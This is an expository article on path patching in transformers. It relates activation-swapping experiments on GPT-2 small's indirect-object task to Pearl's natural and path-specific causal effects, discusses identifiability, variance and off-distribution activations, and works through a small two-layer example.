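# Path patching as estimation of path-specific causal effects in transformers

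## Transformers as causal graphs, and the effects measured by swapping activations

Path patching is an experimental technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. The experimenter runs a language model on one sentence, replaces the output of one internal component with its output on a different sentence, and lets the replacement reach only certain later components. The resulting change in the model's prediction estimates how much influence travels along the chosen connections. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique under that name in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where they traced how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the right name at the end of a sentence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already defined the underlying quantity, the effect that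 a cause transmits through a restricted set of paths, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), using drug trials and hiring disputes as examples.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to sum to one gives the model's probabilities.

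Between the input and the logits, the model carries one vector per position, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding (a learned code for the token and its position), and each layer changes it only by adding its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers can pass results to one another only through this stream.

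GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP). With $h_1,\dots,h_{12}$ for the heads and $m$ for the MLP, and leaving out a rescaling step described below, a layer does this to the stream $x$:

$$x' = x + \sum_{k=1}^{12} h_k(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + m(x').$$

An attention head moves information from one position to another. From the stream at each position it computes three smaller vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at $i$ and at every earlier position, and a function called softmax turns these products into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors with those weights, passes the average through an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at $i$:

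$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight on position $j$ in the head's output at position $i$. A head "attends" from $i$ to $j$ when this weight is large. Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and values determine what information is passed on. An earlier component can therefore change the head's output in three ways, by altering its queries, its keys or its values.

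MLPs work on one position at a time. In GPT-2, each MLP has one hidden layer with a smooth nonlinear activation function and adds its output to the residual stream, as the heads do.

The rescaling step is layer norm. Before each attention layer, each MLP and the final conversion to logits, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the vector's overall size and applies a learned linear map. Elhage and colleagues leave layer norm out of their mathematics because, up to a variable scaling, it folds into the neighbouring weights. That scaling depends on the whole sum, however, so if one component's contribution grows, every other contribution usually reaches the next component a little smaller.

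### How many routes lead from a component to the output

Since the residual stream is a running sum, the input to any component contains one term for each component before it. As a graph, the model has an arrow from every component to every later one, and a direct arrow to the logits from every component that writes at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. An experimenter can test each arrow separately by exchanging a single term in the input of one later component and leaving that term unchanged everywhere else.

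Elhage and colleagues make the paths explicit for small models with attention layers and no MLPs by writing the model as a product with one factor per layer and multiplying it out. The result is a sum with one term per end-to-end path. A one-layer model has a direct path from the embedding to the logits and one path through each head. A two-layer model also has paths that run through a head in each layer. The expansion is linear only when the attention weights are held fixed, and they depend on the input.

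In a real model, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers they cross. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 9 (counting from 0) has two full layers after it. If the head writes at the last position, its output can go through or around the MLP in its own layer, which gives 2 options. At each of the two later layers, it can go through one of 12 heads or around them all, and then through or around the MLP, which gives 13 × 2 = 26 options. That makes 2 × 26 × 26 = 1,352 routes to the logits, without counting queries, keys and values separately. For a head in layer 0, the same count is roughly seven quadrillion.

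*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), treats a network's computation graph as a complete causal graph, in which each component mediates between input and output. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), formalizes this idea. It defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables, and a "hard" intervention as one that replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Patching is a hard intervention whose constant comes from another run of the same model. The paper also notes that experimenters can measure and set every variable inside a network exactly, unlike researchers who study weather, brains or economies.

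### The Mary and John sentence

Tracing requires a task on which the model's behaviour is narrow and reliable. Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary". A short rule gives this answer: discard the name that occurs twice and output the other. They generated sentences from 15 templates, using 100 English first names and hand-made lists of places and objects. Each name, place and object is a single token so that positions line up across sentences.

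The ordinary sentence is the reference input. The model runs on it and keeps its internal values except where someone intervenes. The replacement values come from the counterfactual input, which uses the same template with three unrelated random names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues call the distribution of such sentences pABC. These sentences keep the grammar but have no repeated name, so they provide no reason to prefer one of the first two names over the other.

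*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the choice of counterfactual determines what an experiment can detect. If the counterfactual differs only in making Mary the giver, patching picks out components that carry the identity and position of the indirect object. If it swaps in new names but keeps the pattern of repetition, patching picks out components that represent the names themselves. pABC changes everything about the names, including the repetition of one of them. In all these cases the next word should still be a name, so a component that contributes only this information has the same output on both inputs and gets a score of zero, no matter how much the model depends on it.

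The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one (here Mary minus John) at the last position. As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes, this equals the logarithm of the model's odds for the correct name over the wrong one, because the scaling that turns logits into probabilities cancels out of the ratio. Across 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, or odds of about 35 to 1. The model ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability for the correct name was only 49%, because many words other than names can follow "gave a drink to".

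Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to that probability mainly because the logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that adds a fixed amount to the stream changes it by a roughly fixed amount. Raising a logit by 2, by contrast, can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also ignores any component that favours both names equally. However, it can increase either because the correct name's logit rose or because the wrong name's logit fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

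### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl's running example is a drug with headache as a side effect. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug therefore reaches the patient's recovery by two routes. Write $x^*$ for the reference condition (no drug), $x$ for the changed condition (drug), $Z$ for the mediator (aspirin intake) and $Y$ for the outcome. $Y_x$ is the outcome that would follow if someone set the condition to $x$, and $Z_x$ is the aspirin intake that would follow. For a single patient, the three effects are:

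$$\text{total effect} = Y_{x} - Y_{x^*}$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y_{x^*,\,Z_{x}} - Y_{x^*}$$

The first terms of the last two lines are nested counterfactuals, in which one hypothetical situation supplies a value for another. For the natural direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For the natural indirect effect, the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Pearl calls these effects "natural" because the aspirin level is whatever that patient would have taken. A "controlled" direct effect instead fixes it at a dose the experimenter chooses. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant cannot disable the direct link from drug to recovery.

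One might expect the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because with aspirin held at its untreated level the drug does nothing. Suppose that aspirin alone does nothing either. Then the natural indirect effect is also zero, and yet the total effect is a full recovery. The relation that does hold in general is

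$$\text{TE}(x^* \to x) = \text{NIE}(x^* \to x) - \text{NDE}(x \to x^*),$$

with the direct effect taken for the reverse change, from drug to no drug. In a linear system, reversing a change merely flips the sign of its effect, so the formula turns into the familiar sum. A transformer has softmax, layer norm and the MLPs' nonlinear functions along its routes, and nothing guarantees the sum there.

### Patching one component

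*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these definitions to gender bias in language models. Others had already forced individual neurons on and off, but Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularising the causal approach. Given "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. Vig and colleagues defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", so the neuron is the mediator, as aspirin was in the earlier example.

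Unlike most later researchers, they replaced only a head's attention weights and left its values alone, so the only thing that could change was where the head draws information from. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, replacing the attention weights of 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of replacing them in all 144.

The common procedure today, activation patching, replaces the head's whole output. For the IOI task it takes three runs:

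1. Run the model on the pABC sentence and save the output of head $h$.
2. Run it on the Mary and John sentence and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the Mary and John sentence again, overwrite the output of $h$ with the saved one, let every later component recompute, and record the logit difference once more.

The third figure minus the second is $Y_{x^*,\,h_x} - Y_{x^*}$, Pearl's natural indirect effect with the head as mediator. The sentence stays at its reference value while the head outputs what it would if the names had changed. All the routes that avoid the head (its bypass) carry reference values until they meet the altered output. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that every component in a transformer has such a bypass, because the residual stream runs past it and the other heads in the same layer run in parallel with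 it.

Patching can also run in the opposite direction. Call the Mary and John sentence clean and the pABC sentence corrupted. Noising, the procedure just described, puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and measures how much performance drops. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and measures how much performance recovers. Both have the form of Pearl's indirect effect, but the reference input is clean for noising and corrupted for denoising, and the two scores can differ widely in a nonlinear model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the noising quantity the "natural indirect effect" (NIE) and the denoising quantity the "pure indirect effect", while Pearl's definition of the natural indirect effect, with the corrupted sentence as reference, gives the denoising quantity. Readers who see NIE in a paper therefore have to check which run the activation was patched into.

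Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising only the head doesn't restore it, because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". Denoising only the neuron restores it fully, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output. The pattern reverses when two heads are redundant, so that either is enough for the completion. Noising one of them then has no effect, while denoising either one restores the completion. Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary when the rest of the model is intact, whereas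 denoising tests whether it is sufficient when the rest is corrupted.

Neither direction separates the routes that leave the component. In the Nobel circuit, corrupting the embedding of "Peace" corrupts it for both the head and the neuron, so we cannot tell from the result which of them depends on it. The same problem arises with real heads. Suppose that patching a head in the middle of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 1. The head may add to Mary's logit directly, or it may alter the query of a later head, which then attends to the wrong name. It may also do both, with the later head cancelling part of the earlier one's contribution. The drop of 1 is a correct measurement in each case, but it doesn't show which route produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that affects the output only through a second one looks the same under ordinary patching as a component that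 acts directly while the second one boosts or dampens its signal. Wang and colleagues needed to distinguish these routes when they asked which heads affect the logits directly, a question in which the head is the cause and the later heads are its mediators.

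## What a path-specific effect is, and why a network lets it be computed

Isolating one route through a network requires a change in one component to reach some later components and not others. Holding a variable constant can't achieve this when the variable lies on both the route of interest and another route. Pearl instead fixes individual inputs to the model's equations and lets the variables themselves vary.

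### Pearl's definition

A causal model gives every variable an equation $v_i = f_i(pa_i, u)$. The parents $pa_i$ are the variables with an arrow into $v_i$, and $u$ stands for background facts about the unit under study, such as a patient's age or genes. Let $g$ be the set of edges that make up the chosen paths. Pearl's Definition 8 then has three steps:

1. Divide the parents of each variable into $pa_i(g)$, whose edges to the variable belong to $g$, and $pa_i(\bar g)$, the rest.
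2. Feed the rest their reference values $pa_i^*(\bar g)$, which are the values they take when $X = x^*$. Each equation becomes $f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\, pa_i^*(\bar g),\, u\big)$.
3. In this modified model, $M_g^*$, switch $X$ from $x^*$ to $x$. The change in $Y$ is the path-specific effect:

$$SE_g(x, x^*; Y, u)_M = TE(x, x^*; Y, u)_{M_g^*}.$$

The path-specific effect is the natural direct effect when $g$ contains only the arrow from $X$ to $Y$, and the natural indirect effect when $g$ contains every edge except that arrow.

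Pearl's example has three equations:

$$z = f_Z(x, u_Z), \qquad w = f_W(z, x, u_W), \qquad y = f_Y(z, w, u_Y).$$

$X$ reaches $Y$ by three paths: through $Z$ alone, through $W$ alone, and through $Z$ and then $W$. Suppose we want the effect along $X \to Z \to W \to Y$. The edges outside this path are $X \to W$ and $Z \to Y$, and the equations change as follows:

- $z = f_Z(x, u_Z)$ stays as it was, because its only incoming edge is on the path.
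- $w = f_W(z, x^*, u_W)$ keeps the changed $z$ but takes the reference value of $X$.
- $y = f_Y(z^*, w, u_Y)$ keeps the changed $w$ but takes $z^* = f_Z(x^*, u_Z)$, the reference value of $Z$.

Substituting each line into the next gives the effect:

$$f_Y\big(z^*,\; f_W(f_Z(x, u_Z),\, x^*,\, u_W),\; u_Y\big) - Y_{x^*}(u).$$

Here $W$ receives the value $Z$ has under $x$, while $Y$ receives the value $Z$ has under $x^*$. No single setting of $Z$ can achieve this. If we held $Z$ at $z^*$, the change would never reach $W$, and if we set it to the new value everywhere, the change would also pass directly to $Y$.

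In a transformer, $X$ could be the prompt, $Z$ an early head, $W$ a later head and $Y$ the logit difference. The effect is then the early head's influence on the prediction through the later head, excluding the early head's direct contribution to the logits.

### When experiments cannot determine the effect

Pearl remarks that the effect in this example "is not identified even in Markovian models". A quantity is identified if all models that share the causal graph and produce the available data give it the same value. A Markovian model has no causal cycles, and the background influences on its variables are independent of one another. This is the most favourable case researchers usually consider.

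Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out which path-specific effects have this problem. They assumed very generous data, namely the exact distribution of outcomes in every experiment that sets any of the variables to any values. Even so, the effect is not identifiable if the graph contains what they call a recanting witness. This is a variable $R$, other than the cause, that meets three conditions:

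- a chosen path leads from the cause to $R$;
- a chosen path leads from $R$ to the outcome;
- another path leads from $R$ to the outcome that is not among the chosen ones.

The name compares $R$ to a witness who changes their story, since $R$ has to behave along one path as if the cause had changed and along another as if it hadn't. Without a recanting witness, experiments do identify the effect in a Markovian model. In Pearl's example the witness is $Z$, and the part of the graph that matters is this:

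```
X ───> Z ───> W ───> Y
       │             ▲
       └─────────────┘
```

Avin and colleagues prove the negative result by constructing two models that give the same results in every experiment. In the notation above, $X$ and $Z$ are either 0 or 1, and the population has three equally common types of unit.

| Type of unit | Model A: Z if X = 0 | Model A: Z if X = 1 | Model B: Z if X = 0 | Model B: Z if X = 1 |
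|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, $Z$ is 1 for two thirds of the units when $X = 0$ and for one third when $X = 1$. The rest of the two models is identical. $W$ copies $Z$, and $Y$ is 1 if $Z$ is 1, if $W$ is 1, or if a fair coin comes up heads.

When $X$ switches from 0 to 1 along $X \to Z \to W \to Y$ only, units of type 1 in model A keep $Z = 0$ on the direct edge to $Y$ but get $W = 1$, so their probability of $Y = 1$ rises from 1/2 to 1. The other two types have $Z = 1$ on the direct edge, which makes $Y = 1$ regardless of $W$, so the average effect is 1/6. In model B, no unit's $Z$ changes from 0 to 1, so the effect is zero. The effect depends on which units change, but experiments show only how many units have $Z = 1$ in each condition, because each unit goes through only one condition.

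The obstacle can depend on a single edge. In another of their examples, the AIDS drug AZT causes pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose we want AZT's effect on survival with the edge from antibiotics to survival blocked, so that survival responds to the antibiotic use that would have occurred without AZT. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The corresponding effect for painkillers is identifiable, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers in this model. Blocking the edge from painkillers to survival has the same result as blocking the edge from AZT to headaches, and no variable has to take two values. Avin and colleagues show that every path-specific effect without a recanting witness can be rewritten so that all the blocked edges start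 at the cause. They also note that in linear models the effect can be identifiable despite a recanting witness.

### Splitting the cause into parts

Some statisticians would rather avoid such quantities. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call a counterfactual "cross-world" if it assigns two values to the same variable, as $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}$ does in the natural direct effect. Researchers must withhold the treatment to learn a patient's $Z_{x^*}$, so they can't also observe that patient under treatment from the start, except in a valid cross-over trial, where each patient goes through both conditions. Without such a trial, identifying even the natural direct effect requires an assumption about how variables in the two worlds relate, and no experiment on the cause and the mediator can test it.

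Their alternative is to divide the cause into parts and change each part separately. Suppose smoking raises the risk of a heart attack partly through high blood pressure. Suppose also that nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, while the other components of cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. The cross-world question is what fraction of smokers would have heart attacks if their blood pressure were what it would be without smoking. Under these assumptions, the answer is the heart-attack rate among people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. A trial could measure this rate by giving people each of the four combinations of nicotine and the other components, and its results could also contradict the assumptions.

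In general, the method gives each arrow leaving the cause its own component. Robins and colleagues prove that setting these components yields the same quantity as Pearl's nested expression, except when there is a recanting witness, as in Pearl's example. Splitting $X$ there lets the experimenter send different values to $Z$ and $W$, but $Z$ still has only one value, which it passes to both $W$ and $Y$.

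### The same network under both inputs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the bypass around every component of a transformer guarantees a recanting witness. To isolate the effect through a head, the residual stream must have its new value where it feeds the head and its old value where it bypasses the head. Someone who could run each prompt only once and didn't know the equations couldn't determine path effects in a transformer.

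Neither restriction applies to a network on a computer. The experimenter has every equation, because the equations are the network's code and weights. Once trained, GPT-2 computes the logits from a prompt without drawing random numbers, so there is no unknown $u$ that could differ between two runs. A run also doesn't change the weights, so the experimenter can run the same network under both conditions as often as needed, without the after-effects that can spoil a cross-over trial.

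For Pearl's example, four runs are enough:

1. Run the model on the reference input $x^*$ and record $Y$.
2. Run it on the counterfactual input $x$ and save the value of $Z$.
3. Run it on $x^*$ with $Z$ overwritten by the saved value, and save the resulting value of $W$.
4. Run it on $x^*$ with only $W$ overwritten, by the value from step 3, and record $Y$ again.

Step 3 computes $f_W(f_Z(x), x^*)$. In step 4, $Z$ has its reference value without further intervention because it comes before $W$, and the model computes $f_Y$ from $z^*$ and the new $W$. Subtracting the result of step 1 from this output gives Pearl's expression. The two values of $Z$ occur in different runs, so no run needs both.

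Wang and colleagues' path patching follows this pattern, with the other attention heads frozen in the third run. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a general formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour arises. One can also copy the graph so that each path has its own input. Ordinary activation patching is a special case. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising a component yields exactly the path-specific effect for a set $g$ that leaves out only the edges around the component.

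### Averaging over prompt pairs

The effect for one pair of prompts can therefore be computed exactly. Claims about a task concern the average effect over many pairs, which experimenters have to estimate from a sample.

The denoising effect can vary widely between prompt pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit (the heads that Wang and colleagues identified as responsible for the behaviour) on 1,000 pairs. For 22 of the heads, the standard deviation across pairs was larger than the average effect. Head 0 in layer 10 had an average effect of 0.82 on the logit difference, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.065. This implies a standard deviation of about 1.05, so the effect on one pair can be far from the average. With only 20 pairs, the interval would widen to about ±0.46.

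Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, also found that exact scores for single inputs vary widely, and they argue that a component's effect is a random variable rather than a fixed property. Methods that assemble circuits from such scores amplified the variation, so small changes in the data or settings gave very different circuits. They want researchers to report stability measures routinely.

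More data solves only part of this problem. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish the variation caused by drawing a new batch of the same kind of prompts from the variation caused by rephrasing them. Their improved method substantially reduced the first. Rephrasing changed the discovered circuit because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. A narrow confidence interval over Wang and colleagues' 15 templates therefore supports a conclusion only about sentences of those forms, and the same heads may not be responsible when a user phrases the sentence differently.

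The choice of counterfactual matters as much as the choice of template. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the heads of GPT-2 small with pABC sentences, head 5 in layer 5 had the second-largest effect of all 144 heads. When the counterfactual only swapped the two names, the same head fell outside the top 26. The rankings differ because they average different effects, not because of sampling error. The head helps to detect a repeated name, and only the pABC sentences remove the repetition.

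### Activations that no single input produces

In step 4 above, $W$ has a value that the reference input doesn't produce, while everything before it has reference values. The later layers therefore receive a mixture that may not arise from any prompt. If they respond to it in a way they never do on ordinary text, we learn little from the measured effect about how the model normally works.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of the objection that patching can produce activations outside the model's natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove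 that enough such patches will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes, where every combination of coordinate values occurs naturally. They also found that divergence from natural activations exceeded the natural variation in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations from learned features, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions to patch. They did not test path patching, but it also combines parts from two inputs, and it stays within the natural range only if those parts occur together naturally.

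Leaving the natural range is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, the layer's output doesn't change. In other cases, the patch activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They construct a small circuit that chooses between classes A and B by adding up three units, the third of which is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to a certain class-B input flips the decision to A, as intended, but the two units that normally signal class A stay inactive and the whole score comes from the third. A patch can also appear to do nothing in one context and change the model's answer in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the divergence and repeating the intervention in several contexts, though they have no general method for telling harmful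 divergence from harmless.

This objection does not make the computed number wrong as a path-specific effect, because Pearl's definition requires mixed states, such as the untreated patient who takes aspirin as if treated. The objection applies to the next step, when a researcher uses the path effect to infer how the model behaves on ordinary text.

Some questions also require mixed states, such as whether a later head's effect stays the same when an earlier head changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) considers two heads whose outputs are summarised by the numbers $a$ and $b$, where the second head responds to the first according to $b = ma + c$. Patching the first head alone moves the pair along this line, and patching the second alone keeps $a$ at its clean value $a_0$. The product $(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$ is zero in both cases,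 so even if the output depended strongly on this interaction, patching one head at a time would not show it. An experimenter has to change the first head and separately control the second. When Kadu and colleagues did this for a connection in the IOI circuit, the later head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. They regard the result as exploratory, partly because the comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

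Experimenters can limit the mismatch by taking replacement activations from a real prompt with the same template. Wang and colleagues' knockouts instead used averages over many pABC sentences, and as Vaidyanathan and colleagues note, no input produces such an average. Experimenters can also measure how unusual the patched activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, in Google's Gemma 3, patched activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, with lengths between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original. However, a patched activation could exceed 0.99 and still be unusual, because 95% of pairs of natural activations at the same positions had a similarity of at least 0.997.

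Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations is the right thing to measure. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 small. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the experimenters could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, they scored how well various measures identified those that worked only through a planted pathway, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

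A test further downstream did better. Liu and Chen reran each patched model with the later MLP neurons kept within the ranges they have on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

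In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a subject–verb agreement task when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions known to carry the real signal. The GPT-2 figure is encouraging for the IOI work, although the test can miss unnatural combinations of activations. Liu and Chen also intervened on the whole residual stream at one position, whereas path patching replaces one component's contribution to it and leaves the others at their reference values.

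## A network with four paths whose effects do not add up

In a network with only two layers, we can work out every path effect by hand and compare the sum with the total effect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* uses this one as its running example:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ each add their output to a running sum, as the layers of a transformer do. The sum after the first layer is $A = f_0(x) + x$. The second layer takes $A$ as its input, and $A$ also passes unchanged to the output $Y$, so $Y = f_1(A) + A$. Every quantity here is a single number, though in a transformer each would be a long vector.

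### Giving each path its own input

To measure one path, we have to change the input along that path and leave it alone along the others. The formula doesn't allow this as it stands, because $A$ has one value and two destinations. The paper's solution is an operation called Treeify. Wherever several later steps use the same intermediate result, Treeify gives each of them its own copy, together with everything needed to compute it. Here $f_1$ and the output both use $A$, so each gets a copy. Each copy of $A$ uses $x$ twice, once directly and once through $f_0$, so there are four copies of $x$:

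$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Every copy of the input now feeds exactly one path:

- $x_0$ feeds the direct path, which goes around both layers.
- $x_1$ feeds the path through $f_0$ alone.
- $x_2$ feeds the path through $f_1$ alone.
- $x_3$ feeds the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$.

If all four copies are equal, $G_T$ gives the same output as $G$. To measure the path through both layers, we set $x_3$ to the counterfactual input, keep the other three at the reference input, and subtract the reference output.

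The number of copies doubles with every layer, but the amount of computation doesn't have to double, because every copy holds one of only two inputs and many terms repeat. If $x_2$ keeps the reference input $r$ and the other three get the counterfactual $c$, the output is $f_1(f_0(c) + r) + f_0(c) + c$, and the program computes $f_0(c)$ once.

Using the same counterfactual for every switched path also avoids some unnatural activations. Suppose three components compute the same function $f$ and the next step averages their outputs. If all three use the same counterfactual $c$, the average is $f(c)$, which an ordinary input would produce, but if they use different counterfactuals, the average may not match what any input would produce.

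The paper and Pearl describe the same intervention, but the paths Pearl chooses are the ones the paper labels unimportant. Pearl's chosen paths carry the change. The paper starts from a claim that certain paths are important, keeps those paths at the reference input, and switches all the others. If the claim is right, the output should hardly change.

### Claims that a set of edges cannot express

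Pearl's definition selects edges, so in this network it cannot select every set of paths. With $A$ as a node, the graph has six edges: $x \to f_0$, $x \to A$, $f_0 \to A$, $A \to f_1$, $A \to Y$ and $f_1 \to Y$. To test a claim that a behaviour depends only on the path through both layers, we keep $x_3$ at the reference and switch $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$. But the three switched paths together use all six edges, so any edge set that contains them also contains the path we wanted to leave out.

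A set of edges determines which routes are open before $A$ (around $f_0$ or through it) and after $A$ (around $f_1$ or through it). It includes every path that combines an open route before $A$ with an open route after it, so only 10 of the 16 possible sets of paths can be specified by a set of edges. The other six are the four sets of three paths, the pair made up of the direct path and the path through both layers, and the pair made up of the path through $f_0$ alone and the path through $f_1$ alone.

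Redrawing the graph solves the problem for two layers. If we remove $A$ and draw separate arrows from $x$ and from $f_0$ to both $f_1$ and the output, each path has an edge that no other path uses, so edge sets can express all 16 choices of paths. The problem returns with a third layer, because there are then eight paths, and the one through all three layers shares each of its edges with some other path. Treeify solves the problem at any depth by starting every path at its own copy of the input. Choosing paths is then the same as choosing edges, and Pearl's definition applies unchanged to the copied graph.

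### Switching and reverting one path at a time

Let $f_0(u) = u$ and $f_1(u) = u^2$, with reference input 0 and counterfactual input 1. Then

$$G_T = (x_3 + x_2)^2 + x_1 + x_0.$$

The output is 0 when all four copies are 0, and $4 + 1 + 1 = 6$ when all four are 1, so the total effect is 6. Switching any single copy from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, so the four path effects sum to 4.

We can also start from the fully switched run and revert one copy at a time. Reverting $x_3$ lowers the output from 6 to $(0 + 1)^2 + 1 + 1 = 3$, a drop of 3. Reverting $x_2$ has the same effect, while reverting $x_0$ or $x_1$ lowers the output by 1. These four effects sum to 8. If the reference is the clean input, switching a path is noising and reverting it is denoising, so here the noising effects sum to less than the total effect and the denoising effects sum to more.

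The table adds two variants. In the first, $f_1(u) = \min(u, 1)$. In the second, $f_1$ is the square again, but $f_0$ reverses the sign of its input. Each reverting effect is the output of the fully switched run minus the output after the reversion.

| | $f_0 = u$, $f_1 = u^2$ | $f_0 = u$, $f_1 = \min(u,1)$ | $f_0 = -u$, $f_1 = u^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total effect** | **6** | **3** | **0** |
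| Switch $x_0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Switch $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch $x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum of switching effects** | **4** | **4** | **2** |
| Revert $x_0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Revert $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Revert $x_2$ | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Revert $x_3$ | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum of reverting effects** | **8** | **2** | **−2** |

With the ceiling, the errors are reversed. Either $x_2$ or $x_3$ is enough to bring $f_1$ to its maximum, so switching either one alone produces the full effect through $f_1$, and reverting either one alone changes nothing. Someone who looked only at the reverting effects would conclude that nothing passes through $f_1$, although $f_1$ contributes a third of the total.

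In the sign-reversing network, two different cancellations make the total effect zero, although no single path has zero effect. The direct path and the path through only $f_0$ have effects of 1 and −1, which sum to zero. The two paths through $f_1$ each raise the output by 1 when switched alone. When both are switched, the input of $f_1$ is $-1 + 1 = 0$ and they have no effect, which we couldn't have predicted from their separate effects.

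*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* discusses a similar case, in which $f_0(x) \approx -x$ on the inputs under study. A layer could learn this to erase information that is irrelevant or harmful on those inputs. Testing the paths separately makes both look important, but switching them together makes almost no difference. Their effects wouldn't cancel if the paths received different counterfactual inputs, which is another reason to give all switched paths the same one. The conclusion holds only for the inputs studied, because $f_0$ may behave differently on others.

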